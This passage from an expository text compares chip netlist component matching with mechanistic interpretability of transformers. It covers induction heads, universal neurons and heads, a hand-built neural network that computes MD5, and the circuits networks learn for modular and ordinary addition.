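Removing all three heads shows that the prediction depends on them almost entirely. Removing any one lowers the probability by only about four percentage points, so a researcher who tested the heads one at a time might conclude that none of them matters much.

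Saanum and colleagues removed all the induction heads at once. The two smaller Qwen models then did no better than chance on the chunk sequences, and the largest did much worse than before, though still better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. The experiment shows that the heads matter as a group, but not how much each one contributes or how many the model could do without.

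Redundancy is less of a problem in a netlist, because synthesis tools are designed to remove unneeded logic. Training a transformer has no equivalent step that merges two heads that perform the same function.

### A graded score instead of an exact match

| Step | Netlist | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| List the candidates | Enumerate the cuts of every gate | Take every attention head |
| Describe the component | A truth table | An attention pattern and its effect on the logits |
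| Choose the inputs | Every combination | A few random sequences |
| Compare | The functions are equal or they are not | The head gets a score |
| Decide | A match is a proof | The researcher sets a threshold |

Listing the candidates is much easier in a transformer because the architecture already divides each attention layer into heads. The 13-billion-parameter model has only 1,600 heads, whereas the nine-gate adder has 41 cuts. But a head is only part of the circuit, so the analyst still has to find the previous-token heads that feed it.

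*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights. Its examples include induction heads, which gives the search a reference design to compare trained heads against. A trained head is unlikely to match the design exactly, so the comparison has to allow for some difference.

The biggest difference is the choice of inputs. A program can check all eight input combinations of a full adder. A vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ sequences of 25 tokens, and Olsson and colleagues averaged each head's score over ten examples. A high score is good evidence that the head will behave similarly on other random sequences, but it doesn't prove how the head will behave on ordinary text.

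There is also no natural place to put the threshold. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B have a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, and some reach 0.98. Şahin and colleagues count heads above 0.8. In their ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads exceeded 0.8 at some point, but the scores peaked early in training and then fell, so the count also depends on when the researcher measures them.

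A head can reach a low prefix-matching score without having learned anything. Şahin and colleagues took a network with random weights and replaced one layer's output with that of the same layer in a partly trained model. The replacement output contained information about previous tokens, and the highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

The clearest false positive is a head that attends to the right token but makes it less likely. After A B … A, it attends strongly to B, which gives it a high prefix-matching score, but it lowers B's logit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports a small number of such heads in models with more than 16 layers. In Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model, two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the correct token's logit, compared with six of the top ten in the model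 trained to copy less.

The prefix-matching score misses this because it ignores the sign of the output, much as an NPN test can't tell a carry from an inverted carry. Two errors in the top ten suggest that prefix matching isn't enough by itself to identify induction heads, contrary to the claim in the 2024 study of Llama-3-8B. Also requiring a positive copying score would exclude heads with a negative one but keep the translation head, which scored 0.20 and would be lost with a cutoff of 0.5.

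Tests on random tokens can also miss heads that copy in other ways. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) compares heads that copy random tokens with heads that copy the later tokens of a multi-token concept, and finds few heads, if any, that are important for both kinds of copying.

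## Which components recur across trained language models

Induction heads are only a small part of a transformer, so a useful library would need many other components that recur across models. The universality hypothesis predicts such components, since it holds that separately trained networks tend to learn similar features and circuits. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) write that if the hypothesis is largely true, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of circuits and use it to look up the parts of each new model, but that detailed manual work on one model is much less worthwhile if circuits are completely different in every model.

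Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which their internal representations converge too. They consider the weak version better supported. The evidence for the strong version comes mostly from similarity scores between two models' representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

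A library of heads needs what Gurnee and colleagues call implementation universality, where individual parts of different models specialise in the same computation. Weak universality might not be enough, because two models can follow the same steps but divide them differently among their heads, so that no head in one corresponds to a head in the other.

Recurrence can also mean several things, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. A head might do the same job in several tasks within one model, keep that job as training continues, or have counterparts in larger models and in models trained independently.

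### Several tasks in one model

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. The first task is indirect object identification. In one example, a sentence about Matthew and Robert is followed by "Robert gave a ring to", and the model should predict "Matthew". In an example of the second task, the prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the pencil's colour.

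They found each circuit by path patching. They ran the model on two prompts with different answers and copied one head's output from the first run into the second, allowing only the connection under test to respond to the change. If the gap between the two answers' logits changes a lot, that connection matters.

| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Find the repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads find the second "Robert" | The same kinds of head find the second "pencil" |
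| Pass on the result | Inhibition heads signal which name to avoid | Content-gatherer heads signal which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Mover heads copy "blue" |

Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads at each stage and found 25 that were in both circuits. Four more were only in the names circuit and three only in the colours circuit, so the circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads.

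The model always ranked the right name above the wrong one in the first task, but picked the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads, and one other from the names circuit, to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. This is good evidence that the heads work together in the same way in both tasks, though it isn't a practical repair because someone has to know the wrong answers in advance.

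The 78% probably overstates how much two tasks usually share, because Merullo and colleagues chose a pair they expected to need similar steps. They point out that a circuit for another task, completing a date range with a later year, shares essentially no heads with the names circuit in GPT-2 Small. They also say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) mentions later work in which the model reused the names circuit for reworded prompts but needed extra connections. In the paper's own experiments, some of the same heads were used in a symbolic task and a version of it in ordinary language. But both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may only have handled the answer format. The paper warns against assuming that components will or won't be reused in a new setting.

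Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for important attention heads in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They removed random groups of heads, measured the model's accuracy after each removal, and used a regression to estimate each head's contribution. Removing the five heads that mattered most for mathematics lowered accuracy on a set of school maths problems by 23 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model. Average accuracy on four general tests fell by no more than 1.3 points.

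A few heads mattered for many tasks, and Bair and colleagues call these universal heads. They found one to four in each of five models and none in the sixth, or 12 among 5,424 heads. All 12 are in the first two layers. Removing one of them from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its average mathematics score by 81 points and its coding score by 63. The model then repeated sentences and, on one coding test, answered every question with the same function for checking prime numbers.

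"Universal" here means that many tasks in one model need the head, not that every model has one. Knowing that a head is universal doesn't show what it computes, just as cutting a chip's clock wire would break every operation without showing what any module does. Someone compiling a library could use this method to choose which heads to study first, but would still need to work out what they do.

The search is also noisy. Bair and colleagues removed each head individually to identify the five that mattered most. With 100 measurements, the search found on average only a third of those five, and with 300 it found about half. The researchers explain that removing two of the heads causes most of the loss in mathematics, so the rest of the top five is less certain.

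### Later in training and in larger models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models, a public family with 154 saved versions of each model. They extracted circuits for four simple tasks from models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training.

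The same kinds of attention head appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and the heads that copy the right name formed between 2 and 8 billion.

Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Successor heads predict the next item in a sequence, such as the days of the week. Head 9 in layer 5 was the main one until near the end of training, when it lost this role just as head 0 in layer 11 became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady despite these changes.

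Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step in the names task still depended on the expected kinds of head, to see whether the algorithm had changed as well. The share stayed above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer. It was generally above 50% for the earlier steps, with no sudden shifts when individual heads changed roles. A description of the algorithm would therefore have stayed accurate throughout, even though a list of each head's role would have gone out of date.

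The similarity across sizes has exceptions. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Larger models also tend to use more components for the same task. Tigges and colleagues studied only one family of models, which share an architecture and training data. They expect that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

The same kind of head can also help one model and hurt another. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a word that has already appeared. In the names task, they make GPT-2 Small worse by suppressing the correct name, but they help the Pythia models by suppressing the wrong one. A library entry can describe what such a head does, but the analyst has to work out its effect from the surrounding circuit, just as they do to see that c2670 uses an adder as a comparator.

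Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measured this turnover for induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters, using ten saved versions of each. Of the heads that passed an induction test either when the circuit first formed or at the end of training, only 29% to 33% passed at both points.

Xu also reports that two-thirds of the final induction heads already pass a test very early in training. The two results are compatible. For example, if ten heads pass early, six pass at the end and four pass both times, the early test finds four of the final six, but the overlap is only four of the 12 heads that pass at either time, or 0.33. Early testing is therefore useful for finding candidates but unreliable for assigning permanent labels.

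Xu removed groups of heads that had stopped passing the induction test and found that some still contributed to induction. These had become duplicate-token heads, which find the earlier copy of a token, one of the steps in induction. Heads that had come to attend mainly to the first token no longer contributed. A library that relied on the induction test alone would therefore leave out the duplicate-token heads, which are part of the working circuit.

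A component may also exist only at some model sizes. Bair and colleagues found that removing a single head from either the 1- or the 3-billion-parameter Llama model reduced scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests to roughly chance, while the model kept its general language ability. They found no such head in the 8-billion-parameter model.

### From induction to another job

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task a prompt demonstrates. For example, a prompt might list words with their opposites and then give one more word. To test a head, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They replaced the head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much this helped the model give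 the right answer.

One study tested 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. It classed the top 2% of attention heads by induction score as induction heads, and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. In seven models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, 5–15% of the induction heads were also function-vector heads. The two scores were still related, as function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads.

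The connection between induction heads and function-vector heads was clearer over the course of training. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers saw no function-vector head become an induction head.

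Yin and Steinhardt suggest two explanations for why some function-vector heads lose their high induction scores during training. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex one, which then replaces it. Or these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because they are split between more tasks. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage, which the researchers treat as evidence against the second explanation. The first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Blocking induction heads during training would be a more direct test.

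If heads replace one function with another, the library needs to record the point in training at which each label applies. If they add functions while keeping the old ones, the library should allow several labels per head, and a falling induction score doesn't mean that the head has stopped performing induction.

The importance of induction heads and function-vector heads also depended on model size. In the smallest model, removing either type had a similar effect on the ability to learn a task from examples. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt consider this evidence against strong versions of universality. An analyst could correctly identify induction heads in a small model and a large one but wrongly assume that they matter equally for learning from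 examples.

According to *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), heads often switch between being inactive and having a specialised role, particularly in early and late layers, while heads with general roles are more consistent.

Some training methods make a head's history easier to trace. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studies models that gain layers during training. In its 3-billion-parameter models, most of the strongest final induction heads were copies of early induction heads, trained further. This is the closest transformer equivalent to a chip designer placing several copies of one module, although the copied heads can diverge with further training.

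### Heads and neurons in separately trained models

Successor heads are good evidence that a component can form in different model families. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The test uses a fixed list of numbers, days, months, letters and similar sequences. For each item, the researchers calculate from the weights how the head would change the logits if it attended only to that item. For "Monday", the head passes if it raises the logit for "Tuesday" more than the logit for any other day. A head must pass for more than half of the list to count as a successor head.

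This test is closer to a truth table than the induction test is, because it covers every item on a finite list instead of a random sample. But it shows only what the head would do with an item, not when the head attends to one in ordinary text.

Gould and colleagues measured what one successor head contributes in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using 128 passages from its training data. Predicting the next item in a sequence accounted for 38% of the head's reduction in prediction error. The label "successor head" is accurate but incomplete, because the head also helped complete acronyms, copied earlier words, and predicted items further along in a sequence.

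The researchers also found similar number representations in different models. Items whose positions end in the same digit, such as "2", "32" and "February", share a feature. Replacing the feature for 5 with the one for 7 in the representation of "fifth" made the head favour "eighth". The same method failed for days and letters, so these features can't fully explain how the head works.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for recurring neurons instead of heads. Neurons are the units in the blocks that process each position separately, and each produces a number called its activation. They used five versions of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. They recorded activations over 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most closely correlated neuron in each of the other four.

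With thousands of neurons to choose from, some will correlate fairly well by chance. To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues also measured each neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer, and subtracted it from the best correlation with single neurons. Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four other models have correlations of 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.85, which average 0.85, and the best random mixtures average 0.25. The excess is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no threshold is principled.

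Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in GPT-2 Medium passed. The share was about the same in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Each comparison was between models with the same architecture and training data, and changing either would probably lower the share.

The universal neurons are usually easy to interpret and fall into a few families. Some respond to one word, some to the previous token, and others to a position in the text or a topic such as medicine. Of the 26 letters, 18 have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and to tokens beginning with it. Many of those near the end of the network raise or lower the probability of a group of tokens, such as years. These families would make reasonable library entries, but they would leave almost 99% of GPT-2 Medium's neurons unlabeled.

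Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison at three points in the training of five GPT-2 Small models. They compared models two at a time instead of averaging over four, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, and over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at the next point. These neurons were more stable than Xu's induction heads, although the two studies used different tests.

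The share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on the threshold. At the last point, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. Nandan and colleagues also report that removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while removing all the others, about 94% of the model's neurons, changed them very little. That result is surprising and needs replication before anyone uses it to justify leaving those other neurons out of a library.

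A shared component is evidence of universality only if the models were trained independently. All three universal heads in Llama 3.1 8B have the same layer and head numbers as universal heads in Llama 3.2 1B. The order of heads within a layer doesn't affect what the layer computes, so independent training would be unlikely to give matching heads the same numbers. The two models probably share some ancestry, so their universal heads shouldn't count as separate discoveries.

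### How many parts have a recurring label

None of these studies gives a label to every head in a model, so only a rough estimate is possible.

| Label | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attends mostly to the first token | Three models of about a billion active parameters | 52–81% of heads |
| Part of the names or colours circuit | GPT-2 Medium | 8% of heads |
| Prefix-matching score of at least 0.3 | Llama-3-8B | about 3% of heads |
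| Needed for many tasks | Six Llama and Qwen models | 0.2% of heads |
| Universal neuron | GPT-2 and Pythia models | 1–6% of neurons |

The first row, which comes from Xu, would make a library look far more complete than it is, because a head that attends mostly to the first token, known as an attention sink, often does very little. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that the typical head's output for the first token was 19 times smaller than its average output for other tokens. They suggest that models switch a head off by having it attend to the first token.

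Xu also assigned these labels using artificial sequences, each built around a repeated random token. A head that specialises in legal language or French grammar might attend to the first token because such a sequence contains nothing relevant to it, so the label may mean only that the head was inactive during the test.

Excluding the sinks, the figures suggest that roughly a tenth of the heads in a well-studied small model have a recurring and informative label. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because the rows overlap (the names circuit includes induction heads) and every figure depends on a threshold. Yin and Steinhardt study 2% of heads, but they chose that percentage in advance, so it can't improve the estimate.

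The share for neurons may be low partly because of the choice of unit. One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and one concept can be spread over many neurons, so two models could represent the same concept without any matching neurons. Gurnee and colleagues take their result as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

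## Adders in neural networks, built by hand and learned

Adders are among the components that hardware tools recognise best, which makes them a good test of library matching in neural networks. The makers of one well-documented network built adders into it. Other networks have learned to add, either as their only task or as a by-product of predicting text, and their methods look nothing like those used in chips.

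### A hash function made of neurons

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a neural network as a puzzle. Solvers got all the weights but no explanation, and the network output 0 for almost any text they typed in. The firm later described how a university student named Alex worked out what the network did.

Each neuron in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant called a bias, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. Alex noticed that all the weights were whole numbers. Training almost never produces that, so someone must have built the network by hand.

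Neurons like these can act as logic gates. If *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) computes their AND. Three neurons are enough for a full adder. With *t* = *a* + *b* + *c*, one possible design is:

```
carry = ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2)
sum   = ReLU(t) − 2·ReLU(t − 1) + 2·ReLU(t − 2)
```

If two inputs are 1, then *t* = 2, the carry is 1 − 0 = 1, and the sum is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. If all three are 1, the carry is 2 − 1 = 1 and the sum is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1.

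Jane Street's network needs adders because it computes MD5, a hash function that turns a text into 16 random-looking bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). MD5 repeatedly adds 32-bit numbers and drops any carry out of the top bit. A ripple-carry chain with one column per layer would take 32 layers for each addition. Jane Street instead used a parallel carry adder that takes about 20 layers.

### From two million nodes to a known algorithm

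Alex started with the last two layers, which turned out to be an equality comparator. For each of the 16 bytes, three neurons compare the computed value *v* with a stored value *x*:

ReLU(*v* − *x* − 1) − 2·ReLU(*v* − *x*) + ReLU(*v* − *x* + 1)

This expression equals 1 when *v* = *x* and 0 for every other whole number. According to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), another solver's account, the first stored byte is 199. A computed value of 199 gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, and a value of 201 gives 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. The final neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so its output is positive only if all 16 bytes match.

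The rest of the network was much harder to read. Alex spent hours tracing connections in search of subcircuits that made sense and found none. He then tried to simplify the network. In about 1,500 of its layers, 80% of the neurons only copied a value forward, because each layer can read only from the one before it. He used several rules:

- If a neuron has a single input with a weight of 1, merge it with that input.
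- If all of a neuron's incoming weights are positive, its ReLU never has a negative number to remove, so connect its inputs directly to the next layer.
- If two neurons in a layer have identical inputs and weights, merge them.

These and similar rules reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. The clean-up of the large system-on-chip's netlist had the same purpose.

Alex also used constraint solvers to search for an input that would make the output positive. Even after he had reduced the problem to 20,000 yes-or-no variables, the solver could not finish. Since a puzzle must have a solution, he guessed from this failure that its maker had chosen a function designed to be hard to run backwards, such as a hash function.

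A plot of the layer widths supported the guess by showing a pattern of 48 layers repeated 32 times. Alex asked ChatGPT which common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, and it answered that nearly all of them do, so the count was a weak clue. MD5 is also normally described as having 64 steps. He settled the question by typing in text, calculating several common hashes of it separately, and finding that only the MD5 hash matched the values in the second-to-last layer.

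This was functional matching, with a short list of hash functions as the library and the whole network as the candidate. An unrelated function would produce the same 16 bytes by chance once in 2¹²⁸ tries, so a few tests were enough to rule out coincidence, but not to prove that the network computes MD5 on every input.

Knowing the algorithm let Alex interpret the inside of the network. He had Gemini, another chatbot, write an ordinary MD5 program, and he recorded the values of each variable. He then searched the 32 blocks for neurons with the same values. Some ranges of neurons held exactly the bits of one variable, and others held intermediate results. Researchers have used recorded behaviour in a similar way to match a chip module's inputs with those of a reference component.

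Netlist tools usually identify small components first and assemble them into larger ones, whereas Alex identified the whole algorithm first and used it to label the parts. Jane Street mentions that some solvers worked out the parallel adder, but they didn't need to do this to find the answer. The stored bytes are the MD5 hash of "bitter lesson", and solvers could find that phrase by trying pairs of common words.

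### A bit with the value 130

The network's output stops matching MD5's on long inputs. MD5 includes the text's length in bits in its calculation, written as a row of bytes. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits, and since 384 = 128 + 1 × 256, the bytes should be 128, 1, 0, 0. The network instead stores 384, 0, 0, 0, which is possible because a neuron, unlike a byte, can hold a number larger than 255.

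Alex traced the error to the first seven layers. When the network converts 384 to eight bits, it produces seven 1s and puts 130 in the lowest place. The total is still correct, because 130 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 384. But the later layers receive a "bit" with the value 130. The three-neuron adder above produces a carry of 1 and a sum of 128 when its inputs are 130, 0 and 0.

Jane Street hadn't intended this, and tests on short texts would never reveal it. The error also shows that a truth table doesn't completely describe a component made of neurons. A full adder that is correct on all eight rows can still fail if the rest of the network sends it a value other than 0 or 1, so an analyst also has to establish the range of each input. Alex did something similar for another reason. He calculated the largest value each neuron could take, layer by layer, and found that many could only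 range from 0 to 1.

Trained parts can still be matched exactly if a designer fixes their boundaries. *mac-3*, a program for modular multiplication, uses one small network trained as a full adder and another trained as a full subtractor, and each has only eight possible inputs. *Carry-save Montgomery modular multiplication (SAIR Modular Arithmetic Challenge)* describes a similar program whose developers checked every trained part on all of its possible inputs. Such parts could be added directly to a component library. Matching is harder when training also determines where the parts begin and end.

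### Adding angles

Modular addition wraps around after a fixed number, as a clock does, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Researchers often use it to study what networks learn, because the task is simple and has few possible inputs. Addition modulo 59, for example, has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 input pairs.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer added numbers modulo 113. It placed each number at an angle on a circle and added the angles. For numbers modulo *p*, let *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, where the whole number *k* is called the frequency. The network represents *a* as the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) and combines two such points with the standard identities:

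cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*
sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

It then gives each possible answer *c* a logit of cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is largest when *c* is the correct answer.

On an ordinary clock (*p* = 12, *k* = 1), 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), and the identities give (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The logit for 1 is therefore 1, while the logits for 0 and 2 are 0.87.

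With more numbers on the circle, neighbouring answers become very hard to separate. Modulo 59, the correct answer's logit is 1 and the best wrong answer's is 0.994. Networks widen the gap by using several frequencies and adding the logits. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer's logit is 3 and the best wrong answer's is 1.94.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the Clock and describe a second one, the Pizza, which also starts with numbers on a circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, the average is (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock again.

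The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*, which attention makes possible. The Pizza can double the angle with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*.

The Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Its logits contain an extra factor that shows this weakness:

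Clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)
Pizza: |cos *w*(*a* − *b*)/2| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

When *a* and *b* are opposite, the factor is 0 and every answer gets the same logit. A network can still answer correctly by using other frequencies, which put different pairs of numbers opposite each other.

Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the two methods apart. In a transformer with fixed, uniform attention, the correct answer's logit depended strongly on *a* − *b*, while in an otherwise similar transformer with ordinary attention it mostly did not. When they isolated individual circles in the first network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

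Changing the blend of ordinary and uniform attention could also change which method networks learned. Networks tended to learn the Pizza when they had little ordinary attention and the Clock when they had more. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock. Some networks may use both methods, at different frequencies.

The networks that fit neither description are a bigger problem for a component library. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had representations circular enough for Zhong and colleagues to include in this comparison. With two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Other networks gave correct answers but arranged their numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers did not explain how those networks worked. The test for circularity was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used noisy versions of the known methods. Still,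 these figures fit poorly with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

### A family of circuits

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested the universality hypothesis on group composition, a wider set of tasks that includes modular addition. In another of these tasks, a network receives two reorderings of five objects and has to predict the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 possible reorderings.

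They proposed one algorithm for all these tasks, in which the network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices of the two inputs, and gives the highest logit to the element whose matrix matches the product. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the algorithm becomes the Clock.

Each task has a fixed list of suitable matrix representations. The simplest for shuffles is a single number, which is 1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Two odd shuffles combine into an even one, which matches (−1) × (−1) = 1. The number doesn't identify the shuffle, but it halves the possibilities. Another representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, 7 of the 128 neurons worked with the single number, 119 with the 4 × 4 matrices, and 2 were never active.

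The choice of representations varied across 50 networks that differed only in their random seed. The most common number was two, usually the two just described, but some networks learned others or learned more. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is universal, though the circuits that implement it vary. A library could list every representation a network might use, but someone would still have to examine each network to see which ones it had learned.

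Even the shared algorithm is disputed. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and concluded that these networks use a different method, based on sorting the shuffles into sets called cosets. If they are right, the finite list of representations contains the wrong components.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to carry out one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, for example, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. The sum of 60 and 41 is 101, which leaves 3 when divided by 7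 and 10 when divided by 13. The only number from 0 to 90 with those remainders is 10, so 60 plus 41 is 10 modulo 91.

A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split this way, but frequencies narrow down the answer in a similar manner. A neuron with frequency 17 that responds most strongly to 0 also responds strongly to 7, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is only 1 more than two full turns of 59. Its strongest responses are therefore to numbers a few steps of 7 away from 0. Other frequencies have other step sizes:

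| Frequency | Step | Five strongest responses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0, 20, 39, 19, 40 |
| 17 | 7 | 0, 7, 52, 14, 45 |
| 44 | 4 | 0, 4, 55, 8, 51 |

Each frequency leaves several candidates, but only 0 is in all three lists. McCracken and colleagues call each list an approximate coset. They show that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found the same growth in trained networks.

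The step sizes also give a kind of canonical form. If an analyst renumbers the inputs in steps of 7, a neuron with frequency 17 looks exactly like one with frequency 1. Renumbering plays the same role here as reordering inputs does in Boolean matching, and it lets one library entry cover all 29 frequencies that exist modulo 59. A whole network is harder to standardise because each frequency needs its own renumbering. Renumbering groups the 3,654 possible sets of three frequencies into 126 classes.

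McCracken and colleagues tested the description by replacing neurons in the first layer with simple waves, one depending on *a* and the other on *b*, and fitting combinations of waves to later layers. The networks usually stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, networks tended to learn frequencies that gave exact cosets. This is the best evidence that the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is more than a loose analogy.

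However, the definition of an approximate coset is very broad. According to the paper's proof, any wave-shaped function satisfies the main theorem about these sets. An analyst who already knows that the neurons compute waves therefore learns little from finding approximate cosets.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, goes further and concludes that the Clock, as first described, does not occur naturally in practice. The researchers downloaded two networks from the 2023 study, one labelled Clock and one labelled Pizza, and compared the inputs to neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed the same disc, the shape produced by averaging two points on a circle. They found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks.

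A network that received its two numbers side by side, instead of added or mixed by attention, produced a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat this as the same component too, because the doughnut can be flattened into the disc. But the two original networks' outputs still differed in the 2023 measurements, so part of the disagreement is about which differences should make two components count as distinct.

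### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add ordinary numbers from text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

They found that the models represent a number as a combination of circles and a straight line, which they call a helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The 10-number circle represents the last digit. In 36 + 59, the 6 is at 216° and the 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the 100-number circle, the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342°, the position of 95. Numbers such as 19 and 119 have the same position on every circle but different positions on the straight line.

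To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with one built from the helix for the right number. This raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real internal state for the right number. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably isn't a complete description of how the model represents numbers.

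"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" divides GPT-J's addition into stages. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last position in the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J combines the helices with the same identities as the Clock, but they couldn't isolate this central step. They know the adder's inputs and outputs, and roughly which layers contain it. In a netlist, that would be enough to match a component by function, because the analyst could check every input. GPT-J would fail that test because it gets about one sum in five wrong.

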